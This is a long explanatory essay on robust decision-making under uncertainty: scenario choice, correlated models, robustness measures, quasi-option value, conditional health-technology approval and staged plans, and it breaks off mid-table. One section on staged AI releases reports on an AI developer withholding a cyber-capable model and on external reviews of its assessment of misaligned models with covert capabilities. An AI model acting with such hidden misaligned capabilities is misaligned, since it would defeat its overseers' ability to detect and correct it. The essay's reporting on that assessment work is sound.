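McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested 4,611 release plans on 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios. They drew the sets evenly across the ranges of the five uncertain inputs, in clusters around four futures, or along a line from the worst combination of inputs to the best. The choice of method often changed the plans' robustness scores by more than 10 percent, but neither the method nor the number of scenarios had much effect on how the plans ranked. The main exceptions were rankings based on measures that describe the shape of the distribution of results instead of how good the results are. The ranking by best-case reliability was also unstable, because almost every plan could reach 100 percent in some scenario, which left many ties.

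This is reassuring only on a narrow point, because all three methods drew from the same ranges of the same inputs in the same model. McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and an adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide one. High agreement over thousands of plans can also hide a change in which plan ranks first, since swapping the best two of 4,611 plans changes the order of only one pair in 10.6 million.

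Analysts can also vary the wrong inputs. *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) describes work on drought planning for four cities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Growth in demand affected the plans' success more than rainfall and river flow did. If the analysts had varied only the climate, they could have run thousands of scenarios without finding the main reason that plans failed.

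### Models that share an assumption

When many models favour the same option, each one may not be separate evidence for it. The ecologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of relying on agreement between models in 1966, with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model simplifies, but if models that simplify in different ways all lead to the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that it is hard to say what makes models independent, and that models may agree because they have something in common rather than because the conclusion is true.

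Suppose ten models favour full rollout of the scheduling software, and all ten take their estimate of its benefits from a single trial that the manufacturer ran. If there is a one-in-five chance that the trial is misleading, there is the same chance that all ten models are misleading. If each model instead relied on its own independent trial, each with a one-in-five chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten trials were misleading would be about one in ten million.

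For forecasts, a simple formula shows how much information is lost. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, 17 models are worth 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the figure above 2. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler applied a similar idea to 24 climate models in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011). They compared each model's errors in reproducing the climate of the twentieth century and concluded that the 24 were worth fewer than ten independent models. Some shared computer code, but models from separate research centres also made similar mistakes.

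Errors that models share matter to a decision only if they affect the difference between options. Ten hospital models with the same bad winter forecast could still provide independent evidence about the software, because the winter affects every option equally. By contrast, the self-driving car scenarios in the first section shared an assumption about how fast the cars get safer, which favoured early introduction. Shared assumptions can also exaggerate a warning. The 20 structures behind most of the highest regrets in the study of emission cuts by Rennels and colleagues all used the same damage function, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

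Analysts can test whether models agree only because they share an assumption by listing what the models have in common and replacing each shared assumption in turn. For example, if ten models all rely on the manufacturer's trial, and the recommended option changes when analysts replace the trial's result with a more pessimistic estimate, then the models do not provide ten independent reasons for the recommendation.

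### From a table of payoffs to a ranking

The analyst also chooses a measure of robustness. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the common measures all consist of three steps. The analyst transforms the payoffs or leaves them unchanged, selects which scenarios to count, and summarises the values in those scenarios as one number. The table applies these steps to the rollout example, without using the weights.

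| Measure | Transform the payoffs | Select scenarios | Summarise | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | No change | All | Average | Pilot |
| Maximin | No change | The worst | Not needed | No rollout |
| Minimax regret | Into regrets | The largest regret | Not needed | Pilot |
| Share of models with a gain of at least 20 | Into pass or fail | All | Average | Full rollout |

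Every option comes first on at least one measure, and changing a single number within one measure can also put any of them first. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. If w is the weight on the worst payoff, full rollout scores 100 − 250w, the pilot scores 40 − 60w, and no rollout scores 0. An analyst who may set w after seeing the table can recommend any of the three options, because full rollout wins if w is below 0.32, the pilot wins between 0.32 and 0.67, and no rollout wins above 0.67.

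Real cases are often less sensitive. McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures on 72 plans for expanding the water supply of Adelaide, Australia (125 scenarios), 19 ways of regulating Lake Como in Italy (28 scenarios), and 11 flood protection plans for an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta (3,000 scenarios). For each pair of measures, they counted how often both put two plans in the same order. Two unrelated measures would agree about half the time if there were no ties.

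| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Rhine, flood damage | Rhine, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and shortfall below the plan's own median | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |
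| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

The first row shows that averaging with equal weights and minimising the largest regret would have ranked nearly every pair of plans the same way. The 41 percent for Adelaide comes largely from ties rather than serious conflict. Many plans never met demand in the worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal while the average did not.

The measures in the last two rows are poor guides to choice on their own, so their low figures are less of a concern. Peakedness describes how tightly a plan's results cluster, whether they are good or bad. The shortfall measure compares a plan only with its own median, so a plan that performs equally badly in every scenario gets a perfect score. McPhail and colleagues found that the summarising step generally had the most influence on whether two measures agreed.

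The choice of measure may matter more than the comparison of pairs suggests. The comparison did not include a pass-mark measure, so it did not test the good-enough view. It also ranked the plans on one objective at a time. When one plan does better than another in every scenario, any sensible measure will rank it higher, and this probably happens often if cost is left out. For example, a plan with more desalination plants may well supply more water whatever the climate does. People mostly argue about whether the extra water is worth the money, and none of these rankings covered that trade-off.

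### A lake and four cities

Different definitions of robustness can lead to much the same plan. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared three of them on the lake: giving up some of the best performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing well enough over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins don't report the same agreement with the other two approaches they tried, maximising expected utility and following the precautionary principle. The three definitions probably agreed partly because of the problem they were tested on. When a lake has a threshold in an unknown place, and crossing it may be irreversible, almost any approach that takes this risk seriously will keep the town well away from the threshold.

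Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, found that drought plans for North Carolina cities differed substantially depending on how they generated the plans, sampled futures and measured robustness. Each city had to balance reliable supply against restrictions on water use, average costs and the cost of a very bad year, rather than avoid a single danger.

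The cities had also required that their reservoirs stay above 20 percent full in more than 99 percent of years, that restrictions occur in fewer than 20 percent of years, and that losses in the worst 1 percent of cases stay under a ceiling. According to Reed and Herman, only one of the robustness measures selected a plan that met these requirements. That measure scored each plan by the share of futures in which it met several requirements at once, so its success follows partly from how it was defined. The failure of the other measures is more informative, because cities using one of them could have adopted a plan that scored high on robustness but failed their own requirements.

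### What robust strategies gave up

A robust option usually does worse than the best option if conditions turn out as expected. Engineers and economists call the difference the price of robustness. In the rollout example, a board that chooses the pilot gives up 30 on average if the original weights are right, but cuts its largest possible loss from 150 to 20.

Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, measured how much expected economic benefit is lost by choosing a compromise among several aims when managing a lake. They found the strategy with the highest expected economic benefit and another 399 that make different trade-offs among five aims, including low phosphorus and benefits to future residents. From the 399, they chose a compromise whose weakest result on any aim was as good as possible. On a scale where 0 and 100 are the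 lowest and highest expected economic benefits among the 399, the benefit-maximising strategy scored 104 and the compromise scored 62.

The researchers then simulated both strategies under nine assumptions about the natural inflow of phosphorus, with 10,000 runs of 100 years for each assumption. The compromise lost the lake in 2 of its 90,000 runs. The benefit-maximising strategy lost it within 20 years in all 30,000 runs with the highest average inflow, which was 50% above the expected average. The compromise looks like a good choice for a town that depends on its lake, but how good depends on how likely that inflow is. Those 30,000 runs make up a third of the total only because the researchers ran each assumption equally often, so the result does not mean that the benefit-maximising strategy has a one-in-three chance of failing.

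The pass marks also influenced the verdict. Singh and colleagues required a strategy to keep the lake below the threshold with 99 percent reliability. The benefit-maximising strategy achieved about 98 percent under expected conditions, so it scored zero for robustness before the harder tests began. The researchers also found that all 399 other strategies passed their phosphorus requirement, so they made it stricter for the harder tests. They explain this openly and the change was reasonable, but anyone who sets a pass mark after seeing the results can choose which strategies will pass.

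*On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compared ways of searching for strategies. One search was for the best strategies in the expected scenario, and another was for strategies that met set standards in as many of 50 scenarios as possible. The table shows how each group did in the expected scenario. The score measures the range of outcomes that at least one strategy in the group could match or beat, so higher is better.

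| Type of plan | Search in the expected scenario | Search for robustness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for 100 years | 0.283 | 0.053 | −81% |
| Adjusted every ten years | 0.348 | 0.250 | −28% |
| Adjusted every year | 0.361 | 0.237 | −34% |

In return, the robust search found strategies that stayed robust in new scenarios. Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested all the strategies in 10,000 new scenarios and picked out those that no other strategy beat on robustness for every aim. These included all 7 fixed plans from the robust search, but only 1 of the 90 from the expected-scenario search.

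These losses are rough estimates. A group of 7 plans will usually cover fewer outcomes than a group of 90, so the drop of 81 percent overstates what a town loses if it needs only one plan. The search was also imperfect. In one difficult scenario, the plans from the robust search scored 0.454, while a group that included plans optimised for that scenario scored 0.284, which could not have happened if the search had found the best plans. Bartholomew and Kwakkel conclude that adjustable plans do not reduce the loss from requiring robustness, although the table appears to show that they do. In most of the difficult scenarios, the adjustable plans from the robust search lost a larger share of their score than the fixed ones did.

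Their preferred method, a middle course, optimises separately for the expected scenario and for four difficult ones, then tests all the results. In the expected scenario this lowered the score by only 5 to 13 percent, and it took between a tenth and a sixth of the computing of the robust search. But it brings back the problem of choosing scenarios, because strategies designed for four difficulties may be vulnerable to one that was left out.

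### Limiting the analyst's discretion

The simplest safeguard is to fix the options, models, ranges, measure and pass marks before anyone runs the analysis, as with the scale for rating stakes. Some evidence from medicine suggests that committing in advance matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Analysts often learn during the work that their fixed list leaves out something important. They can add it if they label it as a later addition and report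 the verdict with and without it.

Another safeguard is to let opponents add models. Critics of full rollout will think of ways for the software to do harm that its supporters would never list. But adding models can only make a recommendation more fragile, so this favours whoever attacks it. The hospitals should therefore test the critics' favourite option in the same way, and let the software's supporters add models in which waiting harms patients. Every added model should also fit the evidence that the original models fit. Otherwise, a model that is inconsistent with the data could decide the result, which is the weakness of extreme bounds analysis.

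Analysts can also report several measures. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, recommend this because each measure captures a different aspect of robustness. They found it especially useful to report a policy's average performance separately from the spread around it, so that readers can see the trade-off between the two. The choice among the reported measures matters only when they favour different options, and in that case the board can see that it has a choice to make. Naming the deciding measure in advance helps, because a long list also gives people more measures to pick from afterwards. Agreement among measures doesn't protect against a bad list of models, because all the measures use the same list.

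There is little direct evidence that these methods improve decisions. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no formal study of how people respond to the kind of trade-off displays they recommend. There is better evidence that conclusions depend on the analyst's choices. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

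A similar experiment could test the safeguards. The organisers would use past medical trials that compared several treatments, so they would already know how patients did on each one. They would give teams of analysts only the evidence available before each trial and ask which treatment to recommend. They would randomly assign each team to fix its models in advance, to accept models from opponents, or to work as usual. If the safeguards work, the teams that use them should choose treatments with lower regret. Less variation among their recommendations would not be enough, because teams can agree on the wrong treatment.

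## Whether a fragile recommendation should be delayed, piloted or carried out

A board that learns that one plausible model would overturn its recommendation will probably ask for more time, and sometimes it should. Whether to delay, pilot or carry out the recommendation depends mostly on how serious an error would be, whether the hospitals could reverse it, whether using the scheduling software would produce the missing evidence, and what they would lose by waiting. Full rollout is equally fragile whether the hospitals can cancel the software at a month's notice or have signed a ten-year contract and scrapped the old system, but it would be odd to treat these cases alike.

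The loss from an error is the regret described in the first section. In the comparison of clot-dissolving drugs, a tiny bias could have changed which drug came first, but the leading three were nearly equal. Picking the wrong one of those three would make almost no difference to a patient with a heart attack, so treatment should not wait for better trials. For the hospitals, the regret could be 150, so the other facts are worth examining.

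Decisions can be more or less reversible. The hospitals may be able to remove the software, but that would take money and staff time, and it would not undo any harm patients had already suffered.

The scale of an action affects what evidence it produces. A pilot leaves other hospitals without the software, so the analysts can compare hospitals with and without it, which a full rollout doesn't allow. But a pilot with 500 patients will probably miss a fault that harms one patient in 10,000, and a pilot in a single hospital cannot reveal a fault that spreads between hospitals.

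Waiting for one period gives up whatever the best available option would have produced in that time, which is 59 on average if the original weights are right. Unless the hospitals learn something in the meantime, they will then face the same choice with the same evidence.

### Quasi-option value

Two papers from 1974 showed how to put a figure on keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that people could develop now or later but could never restore. Claude Henry reached much the same result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If people will know more later about what the area is worth undeveloped, leaving it alone today has a benefit beyond what it provides today, because only people who have not yet built can use what they learn. Economists call this benefit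 quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = (average payoff of holding back now and choosing later with the new information) − (average payoff of holding back now and choosing later without it).

This is the value of information from the expected-value section, on the condition that the choice is still open when the information arrives.

Suppose the hospitals cannot run a pilot, full rollout would be permanent, and the software would be used for two periods with the same payoffs in each. After the first period, another hospital group will publish results that show which model is true. If the probability of harm is 0.3, full rollout averages 12.6 per period, or about 25 over both, which is better than never installing the software. Hospitals that wait get nothing in the first period. In the second they install the software only if it is harmless, which averages 57.6. Without the results they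 would have averaged 12.6 in the second period, so the quasi-option value is 45. This exceeds the 12.6 they give up in the first period, so waiting is clearly better.

Someone who replaces each uncertain payoff with its average, and ignores the chance of learning more later, will choose the irreversible option too often. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the hospitals in the example care only about the average payoff and should still hold back.

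Quasi-option value is zero if no possible finding would change the later choice. It can also favour acting over waiting. If nobody else is testing the software, hospitals that wait keep their options open but learn nothing that would help them choose.

### The rollout over two periods

Now put the pilot back on the list. The software again lasts two periods, each with the payoffs from the original table, and a pilot shows after the first period which model is true. The hospitals then install the software everywhere if it works well or weakly, and drop it if it does harm. With p for the probability of harm, and the other two models in the ratio 7 to 2 as before, the averages over both periods are:

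- pilot, then decide: 34.4 × (1 − p) − 20 × p + 82.2 × (1 − p)
- full rollout that the hospitals cannot undo: 2 × [82.2 × (1 − p) − 150 × p]
- full rollout that they can undo, and that also shows which model is true: 82.2 × (1 − p) − 150 × p + 82.2 × (1 − p)

If full rollout is permanent, the pilot becomes the better choice at a p of about 0.15 instead of 0.27. If the hospitals can reverse the rollout and would learn as much from it as from the pilot, the second period is the same either way, so the choice depends only on the first period and the switching point stays at 0.27.

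| Probability of harm | Permanent full rollout | Full rollout they can undo | Pilot, then decide | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 141 | 149 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 118 | 133 | 103 | 59 |
| 0.15 | 95 | 117 | 96 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 102 | 89 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 70 | 76 | 18 |

At the analysts' estimate of 0.1, full rollout is best even if it is permanent, though its lead over the pilot falls from 30 to 15. At 0.2, the best choice depends on whether the hospitals can undo the rollout. Waiting without learning is the worst choice in every row.

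The lead falls by 15 because that is the value of perfect information when the probability of harm is 0.1. Each further period of use reduces the permanent option's lead by another 15, since the hospitals would have to keep whatever they had installed. At that probability, permanent full rollout and the pilot are equally good over three periods, and the pilot is better over four or more. With ten periods, the switching point is a probability of only 0.03. So the original recommendation of full rollout holds only if the hospitals can reverse it or will not use the software for long.

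The result also depends on what it costs to remove harmful software and whether the hospitals would detect the harm. If removal costs 50, the switching point is 0.21, and if it costs 150 or more, the hospitals might as well treat the rollout as permanent. If removal is easy but the hospitals would never detect the harm, because no hospital is left for comparison, the switching point is 0.15 again. An exit clause is therefore worth little unless somebody measures the harm.

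The pilot may also be less informative than the example assumes. If it has a 90 percent chance of going smoothly when the software is harmless and a 30 percent chance when it is harmful, the switching point under permanence is 0.19. If it reveals nothing, the figure goes back to 0.27. (How to design a pilot that reveals enough is the subject of the next section.)

All these figures are averages. People who hold the cautious view have a stronger reason to prefer the pilot. Over two periods, the largest regret is 300 for a permanent full rollout and 150 for one the hospitals can undo. It is still 60 for the pilot, because the hospitals miss the benefits of full rollout for only one period.

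### When waiting is the irreversible choice

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the land stays as it is while people decide, but in many other problems the situation gets worse during the delay. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time even as information improves. Lockdowns and border closures are most effective before a disease has spread too far to contain, which is also when officials know least about it.

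Suppose a new disease has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do 100 units of damage. Closing the border does 10 units of damage itself but, if done today, would prevent all of the disease's damage, so it gains 10 on average. In a month, officials will know whether the disease is dangerous and can close the border only if it is. If a closure would still prevent 90 units by then, waiting gains 16 on average ((90 − 10) / 5), and they should wait. If it would prevent only 30, waiting gains 4 and they should act now, although there is an 80 percent chance that the closure will prove unnecessary. The two options are equally good if a closure in a month would prevent 60 units.

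The same comparison can apply to climate policy, where closing a power station early and keeping it open are both hard to undo. Closing it early loses the investment, and keeping it open adds carbon dioxide that remains in the air for centuries. People can't use the advice to "keep your options open" here until they have compared how much each choice rules out.

### Approve, research or reject

Health services have turned this reasoning into a procedure. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four decisions a health service can make about funding a new drug or device. It can approve the technology, approve it while research continues ("approval with research"), pay for it only for patients in a suitable study ("only in research"), or reject it. For the scheduling software, a full rollout with monitoring corresponds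 to "approval with research", and a pilot corresponds to "only in research".

Their checklist has seven questions. The first is whether the technology is likely to be good value on present evidence, meaning that it would produce more health than the same money would elsewhere in the health service. The next two are whether approval would commit costs that nobody can recover and whether more research seems worthwhile. The last four are whether that research is possible with or without approval, whether other uncertainties will resolve by themselves, whether the research is worth its cost, and whether approval gains more than it gives up.

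If no large costs are irrecoverable and research is worth its cost, the decision follows from two of the answers.

| Good value on present evidence? | The research | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Can continue after approval | Approval with research |
| Yes | Would stop after approval | Only in research if future patients gain more than present patients lose, otherwise approve |
| No | Can take place without approval | Only in research |
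| No | Needs widespread use | Approval with research if its benefits exceed the cost of a poor-value technology, otherwise reject |

Research might stop after approval because patients who can get a treatment anyway have little reason to join a trial in which they may not receive it. The last row is more surprising because it can mean paying for a treatment that looks like poor value. Claxton and colleagues restrict it to cases where only wide use can provide the evidence, such as data on rare side effects or on how much surgeons improve with practice.

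Irrecoverable costs favour caution in these decisions. Suppose a scanner costs £1 million and lasts ten years. Analysts normally spread the price over all the patients it will serve, at £100,000 a year. If new evidence ends its use after three years, the health service has still paid the other £700,000, which the usual calculation leaves out. A treatment that needs no equipment can have the same problem if it costs a lot at the start and benefits patients only years later. This matters more for a chronic illness, where the patient could have waited for better evidence, than for an emergency.

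With such costs, "only in research" can be the right decision for a technology that looks like good value, even if the research could continue after approval. A health service may also be right to reject such a technology for now if, for example, it expects a cheaper competitor soon. Claxton and colleagues conclude that good value is necessary but not sufficient for approval without research, and that poor value is neither necessary nor sufficient for rejection.

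A price cut can move a technology from "only in research" to outright approval, because current patients then lose more by waiting and further evidence usually matters less. But if a treatment might do serious harm, rejecting it or restricting it to research could be right even if it were free.

*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* (Ciani, Epstein and colleagues, 2018) applied these four categories to a repair for complex aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. Surgeons insert a tube through the blood vessels instead of opening the abdomen. Compared with open surgery, the repair cost about £74,600 for each extra year of life in full health, while the British health service usually pays no more than £20,000 to £30,000. It had a 9 percent chance of being good value at £20,000. Even so, perfect information would have been worth up to £11.2 million over ten years.

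Most of the uncertainty was about how many patients die around the time of the operation. There were no randomised trials. One study found that the new method cut the odds of death to about a fifth of those in open surgery, and another found that it multiplied them by five. Because these deaths occur soon after the operation, a short trial could settle much of this, and it could be run without approving the method for general use. Under the rules in the table, the recommendation would be "only in research" if a trial would cost less than the evidence is worth. Ciani and colleagues say only that a conditional decision may be justified, depending on local priorities.

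The cost of waiting is especially hard to ignore with cancer drugs. According to Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, NICE assessed 229 uses of new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022. In 158 of these, fewer than half of the patients in the trial had died, so the estimates of how long the drug extended life relied heavily on extrapolation. Vervaart calculates whether a health service should hold off until the trial has run longer:

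net gain from waiting = (value of the extra data to later patients) − (cost of collecting them) − (health that patients lose while they wait).

Suppose a drug would treat 1,000 people a year for ten years and is likely to give each of them 0.1 extra years in full health. The manufacturer is already paying for the trial. If the service waits a year for more data, the first 1,000 patients lose 100 healthy years in total. If the data are worth 0.02 healthy years to each of the remaining 9,000 patients, they are worth 180 in total, and waiting gives 80 more healthy years than approving the drug permanently now. If they are worth 0.01 each, waiting gives 10 fewer. Approval with research means that the service approves the drug now, continues the trial and withdraws the drug if the results are bad. As long as the service really can withdraw it, this option is very attractive in theory, because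 it provides the benefit of the data without making anybody wait.

### What happened to medical devices in Europe

Approval with research has often not worked that way. *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe* (Drummond, Federici and colleagues, 2022) compared theory with practice in seven countries, which ran 78 schemes between 2014 and 2019. In each scheme, the health service paid for a device temporarily while more data were collected.

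In the French and Spanish schemes, the service always paid for every eligible patient, and no scheme ended with the withdrawal of the device. The authorities only refined the conditions for using it. That might mean they chose well, since they admitted only devices they expected to be better than the alternatives. But if withdrawal never happens in practice, approval with research is close to permanent approval, and the lower switching point applies, which for the hospitals would be 0.15 instead of 0.27.

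Drummond and colleagues found few signs that officials had formally compared the possible decisions before starting a scheme. National programmes mostly offered just one option, either approval with research or approval only in research. A formal comparison needs a model of whether the device is good value, and only England, the Netherlands and Belgium had built such models. In Germany (for hospital treatments) and Switzerland, schemes began when doctors were already using the device, so restricting it to a study seemed impractical or unethical.

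Few schemes had set criteria in advance for permanent funding or for withdrawal. Dutch schemes were an exception until 2019. They had a binding contract between the researchers, doctors, patients' organisations and manufacturers that set out the possible outcomes, including the loss of funding. English schemes tended to run for two years whatever the question, although some uncertainties take much longer to resolve.

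Funding explains part of the gap. In France, where manufacturers paid for the data, schemes covered about 15 percent of assessed devices. England started 5 schemes over five years and Germany started 10, both using public money. Drummond and colleagues also report that policymakers often complained of inadequate data collection. If a service approves a device on condition of research and then gets poor data, it has taken the risk of early approval without getting the evidence that was supposed to justify it.

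### Signposts and triggers

A pilot followed by one decision is the simplest kind of staged plan. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues extended the idea to plans that last for decades. Their approach grew out of Dutch flood and water management. Planners work out under what conditions each action would stop meeting its goals, and use scenarios to estimate how soon that could happen. They then list the actions that could take over at that point and draw the possible sequences like lines on a railway map. The best first action is one that does well now and doesn't rule out too many good sequences.

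The plan also needs signposts, which are the quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which the next action starts. A trigger has to allow for the time the next action takes. Suppose a sea wall can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and building a higher one takes 20 years. Construction has to start after a rise of 30 centimetres if the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, but after only 10 centimetres if it rises by 2 centimetres a year. If planners set the trigger at 30 centimetres and the sea then rises at the faster rate, the higher wall will be finished ten years too late, so they need to monitor the rate of rise as well as the level.

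The hospitals can use their switching points as triggers. Suppose they start at 0.1 and run the imperfect pilot described above. After a smooth period, the probability of harm falls to 0.04, which is below 0.27, so they expand. After a rough period, it rises to 0.44, which is between 0.27 and 0.63, so they continue the pilot without expanding it. After a second rough period it reaches 0.84, and they withdraw the software. (If expansion would be permanent and the software has many periods left to run, they should expand only at a much lower probability.)

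Opinions differ on how precisely to fix triggers in advance. Drummond and colleagues point out that new treatments can appear during a scheme of two or three years and make its original criteria obsolete. Kolt and colleagues note that the main legal frameworks for AI don't specify what information would lead to a change in the rules. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation. However, the French and Spanish schemes suggest that plans without a stated exit tend not to end. A reasonable compromise is to fix the triggers but let the board depart from them only if it publishes its reason.

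### Staged release of AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models make the same kind of choice. They can release a model to a few partners first and to everyone later. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo the harm that users have already done with it. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer cannot retrieve those copies.

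Anthropic held back one such model in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces in full a reply from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners had access, for cyberdefence. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead through the delay, which gave many companies time to secure their systems. The delay was useful because Anthropic and its partners both had work to do in the meantime.

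Safety policies at the leading developers are built around single releases of this kind. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the policies are good at controlling what one company releases but bad at adapting to shocks. Their triggers are mostly internal tests, sorted by type of danger. The policies lack signposts from outside the company, triggers for trouble that spreads between fields (such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory), and agreed next steps. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would file, in advance, their planned responses to set scenarios.

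Mengesha credits the policies with firm commitments to halt a release if the required safeguards are missing, but that no longer describes Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the 2026 version as a plan that the company can change at any time, with reports on overall risk every three to six months. Regular reports can serve as signposts, but there is no trigger unless an action is tied to them.

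The first claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

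A recommendation to keep using the models may therefore be sound for the July models but not for their successors. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among its risk report's limitations. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR also found AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. As with the sea wall, a trigger that allowed enough time at the old pace may now come too late. An approval based on limited capabilities should lapse when a more capable model arrives, and the developer should have to make the case again.

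### Matching the stage to the fragility

Piloting or delaying a fragile recommendation is best in only some of these cases. In the others, it is best to carry it out in full, sometimes with conditions.

| Source of the fragility | Other facts | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The leading options are nearly equal | An error costs little | Carry out either one now |
| One model predicts serious harm | People can reverse the action, and using it will quickly show the harm | Carry it out in full if it has the best average, with monitoring and a tested way to withdraw |
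| One model predicts serious harm | The action is permanent, and a small trial would show the harm | Pilot, unless harm is very unlikely or the action will not last long |
| One model predicts harm that appears only in wide use | A small trial would miss it, but people can still withdraw | Expand in steps, with a trigger for stopping at each |
| One model predicts serious harm | The action is permanent, a pilot is impossible, and others will soon publish the evidence | Delay until a set date |
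| The evidence is thin | Nobody will learn more by waiting, and delay is costly | Choose now, by whichever of the four views the board accepts |
| The size of the threat is unknown | The action will soon stop working, and people can end it later | Carry it out in full now, with a date for review |
| A key assumption holds now but will expire | People can monitor it | Carry it out, with approval that lapses when the assumption does |
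| People disagree about values | They agree on what would happen | Settle the disagreement, because a pilot cannot |

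## Choosing the experiment that could change the decision

Before paying for a pilot, trial or other study, a board can list the possible results and write down which option it would choose after each. If it would choose the same option every time, the study has no value for this decision, though it may still be worth running to inform a later decision or out of scientific interest.

### Two studies of the scheduling software

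Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3, with the other two models in the ratio 7 to 2 as before. The pilot then has the best average, 18.1. The hospitals have time for one study before they choose, either a safety test or a time study. In the safety test, they would run the software on last year's records and look for dangerous schedules. The test would raise an alarm 90 percent of the time if the software does harm and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. In the time study, they would measure how many staff hours the software saves. The result would perfectly separate "works well" from "works weakly", but leave the probability of harm at 0.3.

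| Study and result | Chance of this result | Probability of harm afterwards | Best option | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test, alarm | 41% | 0.66 | No rollout | 0 |
| Safety test, no alarm | 59% | 0.05 | Full rollout | 70.4 |
| Time study, large saving | 78% | 0.30 | Full rollout | 25 |
| Time study, small saving | 22% | 0.30 | Pilot | 4.5 |

With the safety test, the hospitals can expect 0.59 × 70.4 = 41.5, about 23 more than the pilot's 18.1. With the time study, they can expect 20.4, a gain of about 2. Although only the safety test can give a wrong result, its gain is about ten times as large because it tests the assumption that could reverse the choice.

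Economists call this gain the expected value of sample information. The formula is the one for partial value in the expected-value section, with x now standing for the result of the study instead of the truth about an assumption. The gain can never exceed the value of perfect information, which is 39.4 here. Most real studies have too many possible results to list, so analysts simulate them:

1. Draw one set of assumptions at random, using the current probabilities.
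2. Simulate the result that the study would give if those assumptions were true.
3. Update the probabilities with that result and choose the best option again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the payoffs of the chosen options.
5. Subtract the average payoff of the option that is best now.

The expected net benefit of sampling is the value of the study's information to everyone the decision affects, minus the cost of the study and what people lose while they wait, as in Vervaart's formula for the net gain from waiting.

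Suppose the safety test takes up a quarter of the period in which the hospitals would use the software, and they do nothing until the test ends. They get three quarters of the 41.5, or 31.2, and the gain over starting the pilot today falls from 23 to 13. If they run the pilot during the test, the gain is 17.6. If they do nothing during the test and it takes more than about 56 percent of the period, they would do better to skip it and start the pilot today.

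Costs also determine how large a study should be. Suppose the hospitals can repeat the safety test on different records, errors are independent across runs, and each run costs 4.

| Runs | Value of the information | Value minus cost |
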